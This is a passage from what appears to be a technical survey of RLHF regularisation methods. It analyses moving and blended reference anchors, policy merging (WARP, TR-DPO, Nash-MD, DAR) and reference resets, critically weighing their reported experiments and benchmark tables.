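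By the ideal-case formula from the previous section, an EMA anchor with μ = 0.01 and β = 0.1 is equivalent to a fixed penalty of 0.1/(1 + 0.01t) after t steps. This falls to 0.01 after 900 steps and to about 0.001 by the end of the run. A frozen anchor with β near 0.001 would therefore have been a better comparison, but Ramé and colleagues discuss results only for β = 0, 0.01 and 0.1. Their data can't separate the benefit of a moving anchor from the benefit of a penalty between 0 and 0.01.

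The formula does fit another of their results. Late in training the equivalent penalty is roughly β/(μt), so halving μ should have the same effect as doubling β. When the team tried μ = 0.005 and β = 0.2, each change slowed training and slightly improved the frontier.

Ramé and colleagues argue that the EMA anchor does more than gradually loosen the penalty. They argue that the average is a better model than the latest policy, and that the penalty also trains the policy to imitate it. To support this, they averaged the weights of the runs with frozen anchors and found that each average had a trade-off at least as good as that of the policy it came from. But runs with a frozen anchor can benefit from averaging too, since a team can keep a running average of any policy with little extra compute and use it as the final model.

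### Merging separately trained policies

The next stage starts with several training runs from the same initial weights, θ_init, each with its own EMA anchor. In the main experiments there were two runs, and they differed only in the order of the prompts. The difference between a trained policy's weights and the initial weights is its *task vector*:

δ₁ = θ₁ − θ_init and δ₂ = θ₂ − θ_init.

The usual way to merge two models is a linear average, which adds half of each task vector to the initial weights. WARP uses spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, a formula that computer graphics borrowed from geometry to animate rotations:

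θ_merged = θ_init + [ sin((1−λ)Ω) / sin Ω ] · δ₁ + [ sin(λΩ) / sin Ω ] · δ₂.

Ω is the angle between the two task vectors, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the policies. Ramé and colleagues apply the formula separately to each of the model's 28 layers.

The angle matters because the task vectors turned out to be nearly perpendicular. At 90° and λ = 0.5, both fractions equal sin 45°, or about 0.71, so the merged policy is θ_init + 0.71·δ₁ + 0.71·δ₂. The two task vectors were roughly equal in length, so the merged one is about the same length. A linear average adds only 0.5 of each, which makes its task vector about 29% shorter. Ramé and colleagues note that angles of 40° to 80° are typical in supervised fine-tuning. They suspect that policies diverge more in RL because each one trains on its own responses, while supervised models all imitate the same answers.

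The merged policy had a higher reward than either of the two it came from, and the reward was highest at λ = 0.5. SLERP gave a higher reward than linear averaging at every λ, but its KL was slightly higher than that of the original policies. Linear averaging clearly lowered KL.

It is odd that adding two unrelated-looking weight changes should help at all. Ramé and colleagues attribute the gain to the diversity of the runs, and a rough calculation shows how that could work. Many different weight changes can have the same effect on a network's output, so two runs with perpendicular task vectors may still have learned some of the same behaviour. Suppose that each run changes the logits by a useful part, which both runs share, and a useless part that is twice as large and unrelated between runs. Suppose also that the changes are small enough for the logits to change in proportion to the weights.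 The reward then rises in proportion to the useful part, and KL rises with the square of the whole change. With the useful part of one run as the unit, this gives:

| Policy | Gain in reward | KL (relative) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 5 |
| Linear average of two runs | 1 | 3 |
| SLERP of two runs | 1.41 | 6 |
| One run, pushed further to match SLERP's reward | 1.41 | 10 |

The linear average keeps the useful part and cancels some of the useless part. SLERP is the same average stretched by a factor of 1.41. Both patterns match the measurements, and in both cases the policy ends closer to the ideal frontier because less of its KL comes from the useless part. Averaging more runs should cancel more of the useless part, and Ramé and colleagues found that the frontier improved as they merged more policies, up to five. The calculation also implies that further runs add nothing once the useless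 part is gone.

If SLERP and linear averaging produce policies that differ only by a stretch, SLERP's advantage should disappear when the linear average gets the same stretch. Ramé and colleagues tested this by extending both merged policies to twice their original task vectors. The two policies did about equally well at low KL, but SLERP was still better at high KL. The remaining difference may come from layers whose angles aren't exactly 90°, since SLERP stretches each layer by a different amount. In practice, SLERP's main advantage is that teams don't have to work out the stretch themselves.

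The formula covers only two policies, so Ramé and colleagues merge larger groups one policy at a time, giving the third a λ of 1/3, the fourth 1/4 and so on. They meant this to weight all policies equally, but three policies whose vectors are at right angles get coefficients of 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. Although they call the procedure suboptimal, the results varied little over five repetitions, so the imbalance probably matters little.

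### A frontier from one trained model

The merged policy has a high reward and a high KL. The third stage interpolates in a straight line between its weights and the initial ones:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_merged.

The interpolated model is the merged policy at η = 1 and the initial model at η = 0. Ramé and colleagues measured reward and KL at six values of η and plotted the points as a curve. They got this frontier from one merged policy, without further training.

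Decoding-time realignment, from the previous section, explains why the points in between are good policies rather than degraded versions of the two endpoints. It approximates the effect of a different penalty by mixing the two models' logits. Liu and colleagues suggest mixing their weights instead to save computation, since only one model then has to run. If logits change linearly with weights, the two kinds of mixing are equivalent and η is the mixing coefficient, so lowering η from 1 to 0 gives the tilted policies for increasingly strong penalties. The equivalence is exact for a tabular softmax policy, because its weights are the logits.

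For instance, the three-response policy for β = 0.25 has a reward of 0.93 and a KL of 1.27 nats. Interpolating halfway back to the initial model (η = 0.5) gives the policy for β = 0.5, which has about 60% of the gain in reward but only 37% of the KL. Using η = 0.25 gives the policy for β = 1, with 28% of the gain and 9% of the KL. These interpolated policies lie on the ideal frontier because the β = 0.25 policy does.

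This account fits large networks only loosely. It predicts that KL grows roughly with the square of η when the change is small, but Ramé and colleagues found that KL grew almost in proportion to η. The reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly, which is why the curve lies above a straight line.

WARP also gives a theoretical argument that the curve lies above the straight line between the initial model and the merged policy. The argument assumes that the network is close to linear and that the reward at each η is at least the corresponding weighted average of the rewards at the two ends. This is a weak guarantee, since choosing at random between the two models already reaches the straight line.

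In a more demanding comparison, the interpolated curves lay consistently above the trajectories of the two training runs that had produced the merged policy. Longer training helped at low KL too. A policy trained for more steps and then pulled back with a small η beat one that had stopped early. Checkpoints from early in a run are only half-trained, as in Chan and colleagues' overshoot, so a fully trained policy that moves back to the same KL has an advantage over them.

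But most of the improvement came from merging independent runs. When Ramé and colleagues interpolated from a single run, the gain over the training trajectory was much smaller. Averaging four checkpoints from that run, taken between steps 6,000 and 9,000, didn't improve the result. This fits the calculation above, where merging independent runs cancels useless changes, while interpolation only shrinks the useful and useless changes together. Checkpoints from one run share most of their useless changes, so averaging them cancels little.

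*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) and *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) build on decoding-time realignment by letting users set the strength of alignment at generation time.

### Repeating the cycle

WARP uses the interpolated policy at η = 0.3 as the new θ_init, from which the next cycle's policies and their EMA anchors both start. The penalty then doesn't involve the original model. Only the slow anchor and the interpolation at the end of each cycle limit how far the policy drifts.

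Ramé and colleagues ran five cycles with two policies in each. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first cycle, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. The frontier improved with every cycle, but by less each time.

η works like a learning rate for the outer loop. Starting the second cycle from η = 0.5 gave better results at high KL, while η = 0.3 was better below about 65 nats. A team that can run only a few cycles may therefore want a larger η. Merging all four policies, two from each starting point, did better than merging either pair but took twice the compute. In the last stage, interpolating towards the original initial model instead of the start of the cycle made little difference.

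### Preference scores, benchmarks and length

Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger model to use as a gold reward. They acknowledge that their reward model tracks human preferences well only at low KL. As another check, they compared their policies' responses with those of three Mistral models. A policy scored 1.5 points when its response was "much better", 1 when it was "better" and 0.5 when it was "slightly better". It lost the same number of points when the Mistral response was better by that margin, and ties scored zero. The table gives the average scores.

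| Policy | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 (released) | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 (released) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with an EMA anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, cycle 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, cycle 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, cycle 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, cycle 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
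| WARP, cycle 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The run with only an EMA anchor scored about the same as Google's already released Gemma 1.1. The anchor alone therefore showed no visible advantage over Google's training, although that training may have differed in many other ways. More than half of WARP's improvement over this run came in the first cycle, which introduced merging. The second and third cycles added a few hundredths of a point.

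After the third cycle the scores stopped rising, while the reward at a given KL kept improving. We would expect this pattern from overoptimisation. The scores did not clearly fall, though, so the last two cycles may have done no harm beyond using more compute.

Length is probably part of the explanation. Reward models often prefer longer answers, and the policies' responses got longer as KL grew. At the same KL, policies from the third cycle wrote longer responses than policies from the first, so some of the improvement in the frontier between cycles could come from longer responses. The plot of proxy reward against KL can't show this because KL doesn't separate the effect of length from other changes.

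As a remedy, Ramé and colleagues trained a policy with a length penalty, subtracting 0.0005 times the response's length from the reward. Its responses were much shorter. They then merged it with a policy trained without the length penalty. The merged policy wrote shorter responses than the usual policies and had a better frontier. They suggest that training policies on slightly different rewards makes them more diverse and so more useful to merge. The main experiments with repeated cycles didn't use the length penalty.

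On standard benchmarks, the policy from the third cycle beat Gemma 1.1 throughout.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP | Programming | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BBH | Varied hard tasks | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU | Knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |

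A rise of 11 points on GSM8K is large, and a reward model's bias toward long answers is unlikely to explain it. But Ramé and colleagues report no benchmark scores for the initial model or for the run with only an EMA anchor, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise comes from averaging and how much comes from differences in starting point, data and reward model between the team's training and Google's training of Gemma 1.1.

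The evidence for WARP also lacks a comparison at equal compute. WARP took 46,000 training steps across six runs to reach its third cycle, about five times as many as the single run with an EMA anchor. The result is one ordinary model, so generating text takes no extra compute. Ramé and colleagues present the extra training as an advantage because it offers a way to turn more compute into better alignment. To support that claim, WARP would have to beat other uses of the same compute, such as one run of 46,000 steps or a sweep over β that keeps the best policy.

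Google later used an improved version of WARP, alongside other techniques, in the reinforcement learning stage for Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). This suggests that the developers found the method worth the resources it required, but it doesn't show how much of Gemma 3's performance came from averaging.

### Averaging against forgetting

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether averaging also limits forgetting. The *alignment tax* is what a model loses on other tasks when RLHF improves its conversations. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to be helpful and harmless, mainly by repeatedly fine-tuning it on the best of several sampled responses. As the reward rose, scores in reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily. Scores on common-sense questions rose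 at first, then fell.

They then looked for the best trade-off between reward and these scores. They tried early stopping, penalties on the size of the weight changes, training only a small set of added weights, a penalty for making different predictions from the initial model, and a moving-average method from Noukhovitch and colleagues. All of these reduced forgetting but also lowered reward. Simple interpolation between the weights before and after RLHF, the same operation as WARP's third stage, had a better trade-off than nearly all the others across a range of settings.

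Lin and colleagues separately compared averaging with PPO using the standard KL penalty and reached a similar conclusion. In the ideal case the two methods shouldn't differ, because interpolating from a policy trained at β gives the same result as training at a stronger penalty. One possible reason for the difference is that the KL penalty compares the models only on the training prompts, as Kumar and colleagues pointed out. Interpolation moves every weight back towards its old value, so it also undoes changes in how the model translates or reads, even if no training prompt involves those skills. If that is right, two policies with the same KL on conversation prompts could have forgotten very different amounts, and the usual frontier plot would understate the value of averaging.

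Mixing pretraining data into RLHF didn't clearly beat averaging. Lin and colleagues added up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. This preserved reading comprehension better than averaging did, but it preserved common sense and translation less well. The added text was only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may not have covered many of the skills that needed protection.

Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and interpolated between the initial and trained weights in one block at a time. Surprisingly, interpolating the block nearest the input raised both the reward and the scores on other tasks, and the same happened with models trained by DPO and PPO. If the policy had been at the best point for its KL, a partial return to the initial weights should have lowered the reward. They argue that early layers represent features such as word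 meanings, which conversation and the other tasks share, so the two sets of weights complement each other there. Alternatively, RLHF may have changed these layers in ways that did nothing for the reward, like the useless changes that merging cancels.

They used this finding to choose a different degree of interpolation for each block. Their method fixes the average degree and adjusts each block's degree so that the merged model assigns high probability to the fully trained policy's responses. It consistently beat uniform interpolation with three blocks, but did slightly worse with six or nine blocks than with three, probably because it started to overfit the reward.

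To check that the benefit wasn't specific to their own reward model, Lin and colleagues applied the method to Zephyr-7B-β, an open chat model trained with DPO, and had GPT-4 compare the model's answers with GPT-4's own. The win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, reading comprehension from 37.5 to 38.9, and translation from 36.6 to 37.2, while common sense stayed about the same. On a second Zephyr model, the win rate rose only from 11.3% to 11.5%, and reading comprehension from 41.2 to 42.5. These gains are small, but they required no further RLHF, only a search over three numbers after training.

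## Anchors that follow the policy or blend with it: TR-DPO and DAR

WARP used an EMA anchor as one part of a longer procedure. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested moving anchors on their own, in DPO and two related methods. They call the DPO version TR-DPO, after trust-region methods, which limit each optimisation step to a zone around the current point. A *soft update* moves the anchor's weights a fraction μ of the way towards the policy's weights after every training step, which makes it an EMA anchor. A *hard update* replaces the anchor with a copy of the policy at fixed intervals, which is a reference reset. The preference data stay the same throughout.

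### What a moving anchor does to the DPO gradient

For one pair of responses, the gradient of the DPO loss is

∇L = −β · σ(−M) · ∇[ log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) ],

where M is the difference between the two responses' DPO scores, β · log(π/π_a), and π_a is the anchor. The anchor appears only in M. It therefore affects how hard DPO pushes on a pair, but not in which direction.

With a frozen anchor, the weight σ(−M) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy learns. At β = 0.05, a pair whose log-ratios differ by 44 nats has M = 2.2 and a weight of 0.1. A hard update resets M to zero and the weight to 0.5, so DPO pushes the pair five times as hard even though the policy already separates it well.

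Soft updates keep M small throughout training. With μ = 0.6, the setting in most of the experiments on smaller models, the anchor trails the policy by only about two-thirds of a step. Even if every step widened a pair's gap by a full nat, M would be about 0.03 and the weight 0.49. All pairs then get almost equal weight in the loss, and the anchor hardly restrains the policy, so how far the policy moves depends mostly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

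Gorbatovski and colleagues had a different reason for moving the anchor. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses often both fall, so probability moves to responses outside the dataset. They suspect that DPO gets stuck there because the curvature of the loss vanishes as M grows, and that resetting the anchor restores the curvature. But the gradient shrinks too, so a flat loss also stops pushing the policy in the harmful direction, and a reset restarts that push.

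They do have some support from a toy problem with nine possible responses and one preference pair. Over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability to the seven responses outside the pair, while both versions of TR-DPO moved it to the preferred response. But lowering β also keeps the weight near 0.5, as they point out, so the explanation isn't specific to a moving anchor.

### Win rates

The main experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, trained on conversations or on summaries of Reddit posts. Besides DPO, the team tried IPO and KTO, which scores good and bad responses separately instead of by the difference between them. GPT-4 compared each policy with its counterpart trained with a frozen anchor, using 500 prompts.

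Hard updates every 512 steps won more often than they lost in 15 of 18 comparisons, and soft updates with μ = 0.6 did so in 10. With 500 prompts, the gap between wins and losses has a standard error of about four points, so many of these results could be due to chance. The largest gains came from hard updates on summaries. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the win and loss rates were 49.4% and 41.0% for DPO, 52.5% and 38.2% for IPO, and 50.8% and 35.8% for KTO.

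These gains are hard to explain. One pass over the 73,396 summary pairs in batches of 128 takes about 573 steps, so updating the reference model every 512 steps means updating it only once, with 61 steps left. By then the learning rate, which decays linearly, is below 13% of its peak. So little training seems unlikely to produce a 15-point lead, and differences between individual runs may account for much of it.

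A test of other settings on conversations also suggests that single runs vary a lot. KTO with an update every 1,024 steps lost 79.0% to 11.8%, even though it was ordinary KTO for the first 1,024 of its roughly 1,256 steps. With an update every 512 steps, it won 40.4% to 33.6%.

The same test makes the soft-update results hard to explain. For DPO, hard updates every 64 steps lost 51.0% to 29.6%, and intervals below 16 made training unstable, perhaps because an anchor that follows the policy too closely lets it drift too far. But soft updates with μ between 0.1 and 0.7 all won, even though their anchors follow the policy more closely. At μ = 0.1 the anchor's weights are 9 steps old on average, against about 32 for a hard update every 64 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, describes TR-DPO as mixing the weights only once every set number of steps. That would make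 the anchor lag much further behind and remove the contradiction, but Gorbatovski and colleagues describe a soft update at every step.

They also trained Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters, using μ = 0.8 or a hard update every 32 steps. The table gives win rates, corrected for response length, on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions.

| Method | Base, frozen | Base, soft | Base, hard | Instruct, frozen | Instruct, soft | Instruct, hard |
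|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The gains for DPO and IPO on the base model are too large to be explained by noise in the judging. But the frozen-anchor results come from another paper, whose setup the team copied, so small differences in training could contribute. The runs with resets also had about 14 each, which in the ideal case is equivalent to dividing β by 15, and the table has no frozen-anchor run with such a weak penalty.

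Moving the anchor adds only 3% to 7% to the training time, but it requires keeping the anchor in memory. With a frozen anchor and a fixed dataset, a team can compute the anchor's probabilities once and then unload it.

### Quality at the same KL

A plot of quality against KL from the initial model provides more useful evidence. It covers the 2.8-billion-parameter policies trained on conversations at various values of β. On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4 rated their responses to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as coherence, helpfulness and harmlessness. At low KL, policies with moving and frozen anchors scored similarly. At higher KL, the frozen-anchor policies' scores began to fall, while the moving-anchor policies' scores reached a higher peak.

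TR-DPO with β = 0.03 ended at about the same KL as DPO with β = 0.01. In the ideal case, hard updates would produce exactly this match, because two resets divide the run into three rounds, and three rounds at 0.03 are equivalent to one at 0.01. The close match is probably partly luck, since the third round was short and DPO runs don't reach the exact optimum, but the resets seem to have loosened the penalty by roughly the expected amount.

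The ideal case doesn't predict a difference in quality between those policies, but TR-DPO's scores were clearly higher. At this matched KL, the TR-DPO policies also gave higher probability to both the preferred and the rejected responses in the dataset, so less probability had moved to unfamiliar text. This suggests a real improvement in the trade-off, at least for quality as measured by GPT-4.

The comparison somewhat favoured TR-DPO because the team chose the method's update settings partly for their gains on these same quality scores. A 2026 retest, described in the next section, compares resets with a wider range of fixed penalties.

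### Nash learning and the blended anchor

A hard update removes the initial model from the objective, while a blended anchor keeps some of it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a blended anchor with a preference model in place of an ordinary reward. The preference model takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer one to the other. It can represent circular preferences, where people tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which a single score per response cannot. The goal of training is a *Nash equilibrium*, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

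They add a penalty of strength β₀ for moving away from the initial model. Each step of their algorithm, Nash-MD, first forms a geometric mixture of the initial model and the current policy π_t:

π_mix(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α), with α = η·β₀,

where η is the step size. The next policy maximises its chance of beating π_mix, with a KL penalty of strength 1/η towards π_mix. The mixture is therefore both the opponent and the anchor. Multiplying α by 1/η gives β₀, in line with the resting point of a blended anchor worked out earlier.

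For a tabular policy, Munos and colleagues prove that the policy comes within 8/(β₀²·(T+1)) nats of the equilibrium after T steps. The proof uses a shrinking step size that sets α to 2/(t+2) at step t. The anchor starts as the initial model, becomes an even blend by step 2, and is 90% current policy by step 18. Although the anchor follows the policy more and more closely, training still converges to the equilibrium for the original penalty. The bound shrinks slowly, however, and with β₀ = 0.1 it takes about 8,000 steps to guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 nats.

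In their experiment on Reddit summaries, the neural-network version uses the mixture only as the opponent and keeps the KL penalty towards the frozen initial model, so the results are evidence for blended opponents and are less relevant to anchors. A large language model judge preferred the policy trained with α = 0.125 to one trained against itself 59% of the time, and to one trained against the initial model 84% of the time.

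### Two penalties as one

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, put a blended anchor into ordinary RLHF. They begin with two penalties, one towards the initial model and one towards the current policy π_t:

E[A(y)] − β · [ α · KL(π‖π₀) + (1−α) · KL(π‖π_t) ].

A(y) is the *advantage*, the response's reward minus the average reward of the current policy's responses to that prompt. Writing out both KL terms as averages over π gives

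Σ π(y) · [ log π(y) − α · log π₀(y) − (1−α) · log π_t(y) ].

The last two logarithms combine into the log of π₀^α · π_t^(1−α). This product doesn't sum to one over all responses, so let C be its sum and divide by it to get the blend π_mix. The weighted sum of the two penalties is then

KL(π‖π_mix) − log C.

C doesn't depend on π, so the two penalties have the same best policy as a single penalty towards the blend. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves the same identity for any number of anchors.

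By the argument for the tilted policy, the optimum is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · e^(A(y)/β).

He and colleagues train towards π* by minimising KL(π*‖π), the direction that favours spreading probability widely. Only the part −Σ π*(y) · log π(y) depends on π. The available responses come from π_t, so each one needs a weight proportional to π*/π_t, which gives the loss

L = −E_(y∼π_t) [ (π₀(y)/π_t(y))^α · e^(A(y)/β) · log π(y) ].

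This is supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own responses, with a weight for each. The weight rises with the reward and falls if the current policy already writes the response much more often than the initial model did. The method, *dual-regularized advantage regression* (DAR), samples four responses per prompt, rescales the advantages by their standard deviation, and caps each weight at 20.

With the settings used in the main experiments (α = 0.1 and β = 0.05), the cap brings DAR close to fine-tuning on above-average responses and ignoring the rest. A response only 0.15 standard deviations above average has an advantage factor of about 20, and one a full standard deviation above average has a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. The pull towards the initial model would affect the second response's weight only if the current policy gave it more than e^170 times its probability under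 the initial model.

The pull is still useful because it affects responses close to the average. When He and colleagues removed it by setting α to 0, responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended.

### How well DAR performs

He et al. compared DAR with GRPO, RLOO and PPO by training Qwen2-7B on summaries, helpful conversations and harmless conversations. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, scored each response from 1 to 10 for training. GPT-4 Turbo preferred DAR's responses to the initial model's 92.4% of the time on average, against 85.2% for GRPO, 83.5% for RLOO and 78.8% for PPO. DAR also had a higher average than RLOO, 82.6% against 76.7%, with a different base model, scorer and judge.

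The biggest gap was on summaries, where DAR won 98.3% of the time and GRPO 83.0%. Length may explain much of the gap. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports the same 98.3% for summaries averaging 250 characters, while RLOO's averaged 162. Simply fine-tuning on the best of several samples produced 409-character summaries and won 98.1% of the time. On helpful conversations, DAR beat RLOO with slightly shorter responses, so length can't explain that result.

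It is also unclear how much of DAR's success comes from its anchor. He et al. tested a REINFORCE-style method with the same two penalties but without the fine-tuning loss or the cap on weights, and its reward collapsed during training, so the blended anchor alone was not enough.

### A frontier with two different axes

He et al. also plotted reward against KL on all three datasets, varying β for each method. In these plots, DAR had a higher reward at a lower KL than PPO, RLOO and GRPO, and the paper concludes that it "consistently dominates the Pareto frontier". However, the horizontal axis doesn't measure the same thing for every method. DAR has two penalties, so the paper reports an "α-interpolated KL" for it, while the baselines are penalized only for diverging from the initial model.

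In the three-response example, the policy for β = 0.25 has a reward of 0.93 and is 1.27 nats from the initial model. Suppose that it is also DAR's current policy, so its KL to π_t is zero. With α = 0.1, the value used in the plots, the "interpolated" KL is 0.13 nats if it means the weighted sum of the two KLs, but only 0.006 nats if it means the KL to the normalised blend. The two differ by −log C. This gap doesn't affect which policy is best at one step, but it does affect a plot, because it changes as π_t moves.

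On either reading, the same policy would appear to dominate itself. A real DAR policy isn't identical to π_t, but the two should be close because DAR refreshes π_t every four gradient steps. If the plots show the weighted sum, a DAR policy plotted at 2 nats could be up to 20 nats from the initial model. Correcting the axis would stretch DAR's curves up to tenfold to the right, and the plots don't rule out that they would then fall on or below the baselines' curves.

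The height of the curves doesn't depend on the horizontal axis. DAR's peak reward was higher than the baselines' on summaries and helpful conversations, and about the same on harmless ones. GRPO's sweep went down to β = 0.001, so it could also move far from the reference policy. DAR may well reach rewards that the baselines didn't, but the plots don't establish that it gets more reward at the same KL. The scores also came from the model that supplied the training reward, so the plots compare only proxy reward.

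### Whether fixed anchors confine training to an overlap

He et al. explain their results in terms of two regions. They argue that in PPO, the KL penalty keeps the policy near the initial model, while the clip keeps it near the current policy. As the current policy moves away from the initial model, the two regions overlap less, and good policies outside the overlap become unreachable. Combining both limits in one objective is meant to make those policies reachable.

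To test this, they trained two versions of PPO on helpful conversations, both with the two penalties: Dual-PPO, which has no clip, and Dual-PPO-Clip, which keeps it. The αβ column shows the strength of the pull towards the initial model.

| Method | Average reward | Win rate over initial model | Win rate over PPO | αβ | Learning rate | Passes over each batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.070 | 80.87% | – | 0.03 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 |
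| Dual-PPO | 9.522 | 88.40% | 58.52% | 0.006 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Dual-PPO-Clip | 9.581 | 90.37% | 60.39% | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |

Both new versions beat PPO, but their pull towards the initial model was three to five times weaker, and their learning rate was three times higher. A weaker pull should increase reward wherever the anchor is. The team also chose from 25 combinations of α and β for the new versions, but from only five values of β for PPO.

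The frontier plot for these methods is more informative because it varies β. Dual-PPO-Clip used α = 0.9, so its pull towards the reference policy ranged from 0.009 to 0.09, almost the same as PPO's 0.01 to 0.1. Even if the plot used the blended KL, it would understate this method's KL by only about 10%. Yet its frontier was better than PPO's. The two objectives differed only by a very weak extra pull towards the current policy, so the learning rate and the number of passes are more likely to explain the better frontier.

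This result also counts against the overlap explanation. Dual-PPO-Clip has the same clip as PPO, nearly the same pull towards the initial model, and one more penalty. If the overlap limited PPO's reward, it should have limited Dual-PPO-Clip's at least as much, but Dual-PPO-Clip had the highest reward of the three.

The picture also has a more basic problem, because the KL penalty discourages distance without limiting it, and the clip limits each update but not the total change. A blended anchor doesn't make new responses possible either, because for any α above zero, the blend gives zero probability to any response that has zero probability under the initial model.

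He and colleagues also attribute the widening gap between PPO and the two new versions at higher KL to the shrinking overlap. For Dual-PPO, where α was 0.3, a blended axis would produce the same pattern by itself, because it would understate KL by more nats as the policy moved further from the initial model. Running PPO with the new versions' learning rate and number of passes, and plotting all three by KL from the initial model, would show whether any advantage from the second penalty remains.

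## Reference resets tested against every fixed penalty

To show that a moving reference model does more than weaken the KL penalty, a study has to compare it with fixed reference models over a range of β, plot every policy by its KL from the initial model, and measure quality with a reward that the policies weren't trained on. Ackermann and colleagues did all three in their 2026 test of reference resets.

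The idea came from a side result in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), in which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama trained policies in rounds. Before each new round, they retrained the reward model, giving more weight to old preference pairs that resembled the current policy's responses. They also reset the reference policy to the current policy, because the retrained reward model should be most accurate there. To separate the two changes, they tried resetting the reference policy while keeping the old reward model. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the win rate against human-written summaries rose from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two-thirds of the way to the full method's 71.7%. This is odd, since the stated reason for the reset doesn't apply to the old reward model. However, it was a single run, and the paper's β sweep compared fixed penalties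 with the full method, not with the reset alone.

### A sweep over β with a gold reward

The 2026 experiment used the same task, summarising Reddit posts, and the same gold reward model, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The gold model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries from the initial model, and a proxy reward model learned from those labels. The policies came from four open models, two Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion.

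Ackermann and colleagues trained them with Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the penalty has the same strength on easy and hard prompts. They made only one update per batch, so the clip has no effect and the algorithm reduces to REINFORCE with the group's average reward as a baseline. Because the algorithm is this simple, a difference between a reset run and a fixed-penalty run is easier to attribute to the anchor than in the DAR experiments.

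The reset runs replaced the anchor every 200 steps. For Pythia 1B, the team tried six fixed penalties from 0.03 to 0.08 without resets and five from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. Although the penalties in the reset runs are larger, after seven rounds (1,400 steps) they ideally correspond to fixed penalties of 0.029 to 0.057. The fixed sweep covers nearly all of that range, so this comparison is much fairer than the earlier ones.

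No fixed penalty matched the runs with resets on the plot of gold reward against KL from the initial model. Lowering β moved the frozen-anchor policies further from the initial model, but their gold reward stayed below that of the runs with resets.

A second control kept the reference policy fixed and set the penalty to β/i in round i. Under exact optimisation, each round would then end at the same policy as the corresponding round with resets. This schedule clearly did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

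The schedule may have been at a disadvantage because it moves more slowly. For an ideal policy that has just finished four rounds, a reset reduces the penalty's gradient to zero, so nothing offsets the reward gradient. The schedule only lowers the penalty coefficient from β/4 to β/5, and the penalty still cancels four-fifths of the reward gradient. The scheduled run therefore needs roughly five times as many steps to get equally close to the same optimum, but it had the same number of steps per round. Slow progress could explain a lower final score, but it doesn't obviously explain less gold reward at the same KL, because in the ideal case a policy halfway between two optima is still near the frontier.

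With 1,500 steps in total, longer intervals between resets gave more gold reward at the same KL. Ackermann and colleagues settled on 200 steps because 400 took too much compute, and they acknowledge that resets need many more gradient steps than other methods. The 2025 paper reported the same pattern with PPO and attributed it to the value model, which is inaccurate for a while after each restart. The newer runs use GRPO, which has no value model, so the pattern there must have another cause.

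The plot covers one small model on one task, scored by one gold model. The gold model also supplied the training labels, so its scores are correct by definition within the experiment, but any bias it has, say toward a certain style of summary, would affect every number. At least one other method has also beaten a β sweep in this setting. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) swept β for Dr.GRPO with the same model and task, and reported a higher peak gold reward for a method that holds back updates where the reward model is unreliable. A tuned fixed penalty seems to leave a good deal of room for improvement.

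### Win rates and a retest of TR-DPO

The gold model also compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Initial model | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed anchor | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
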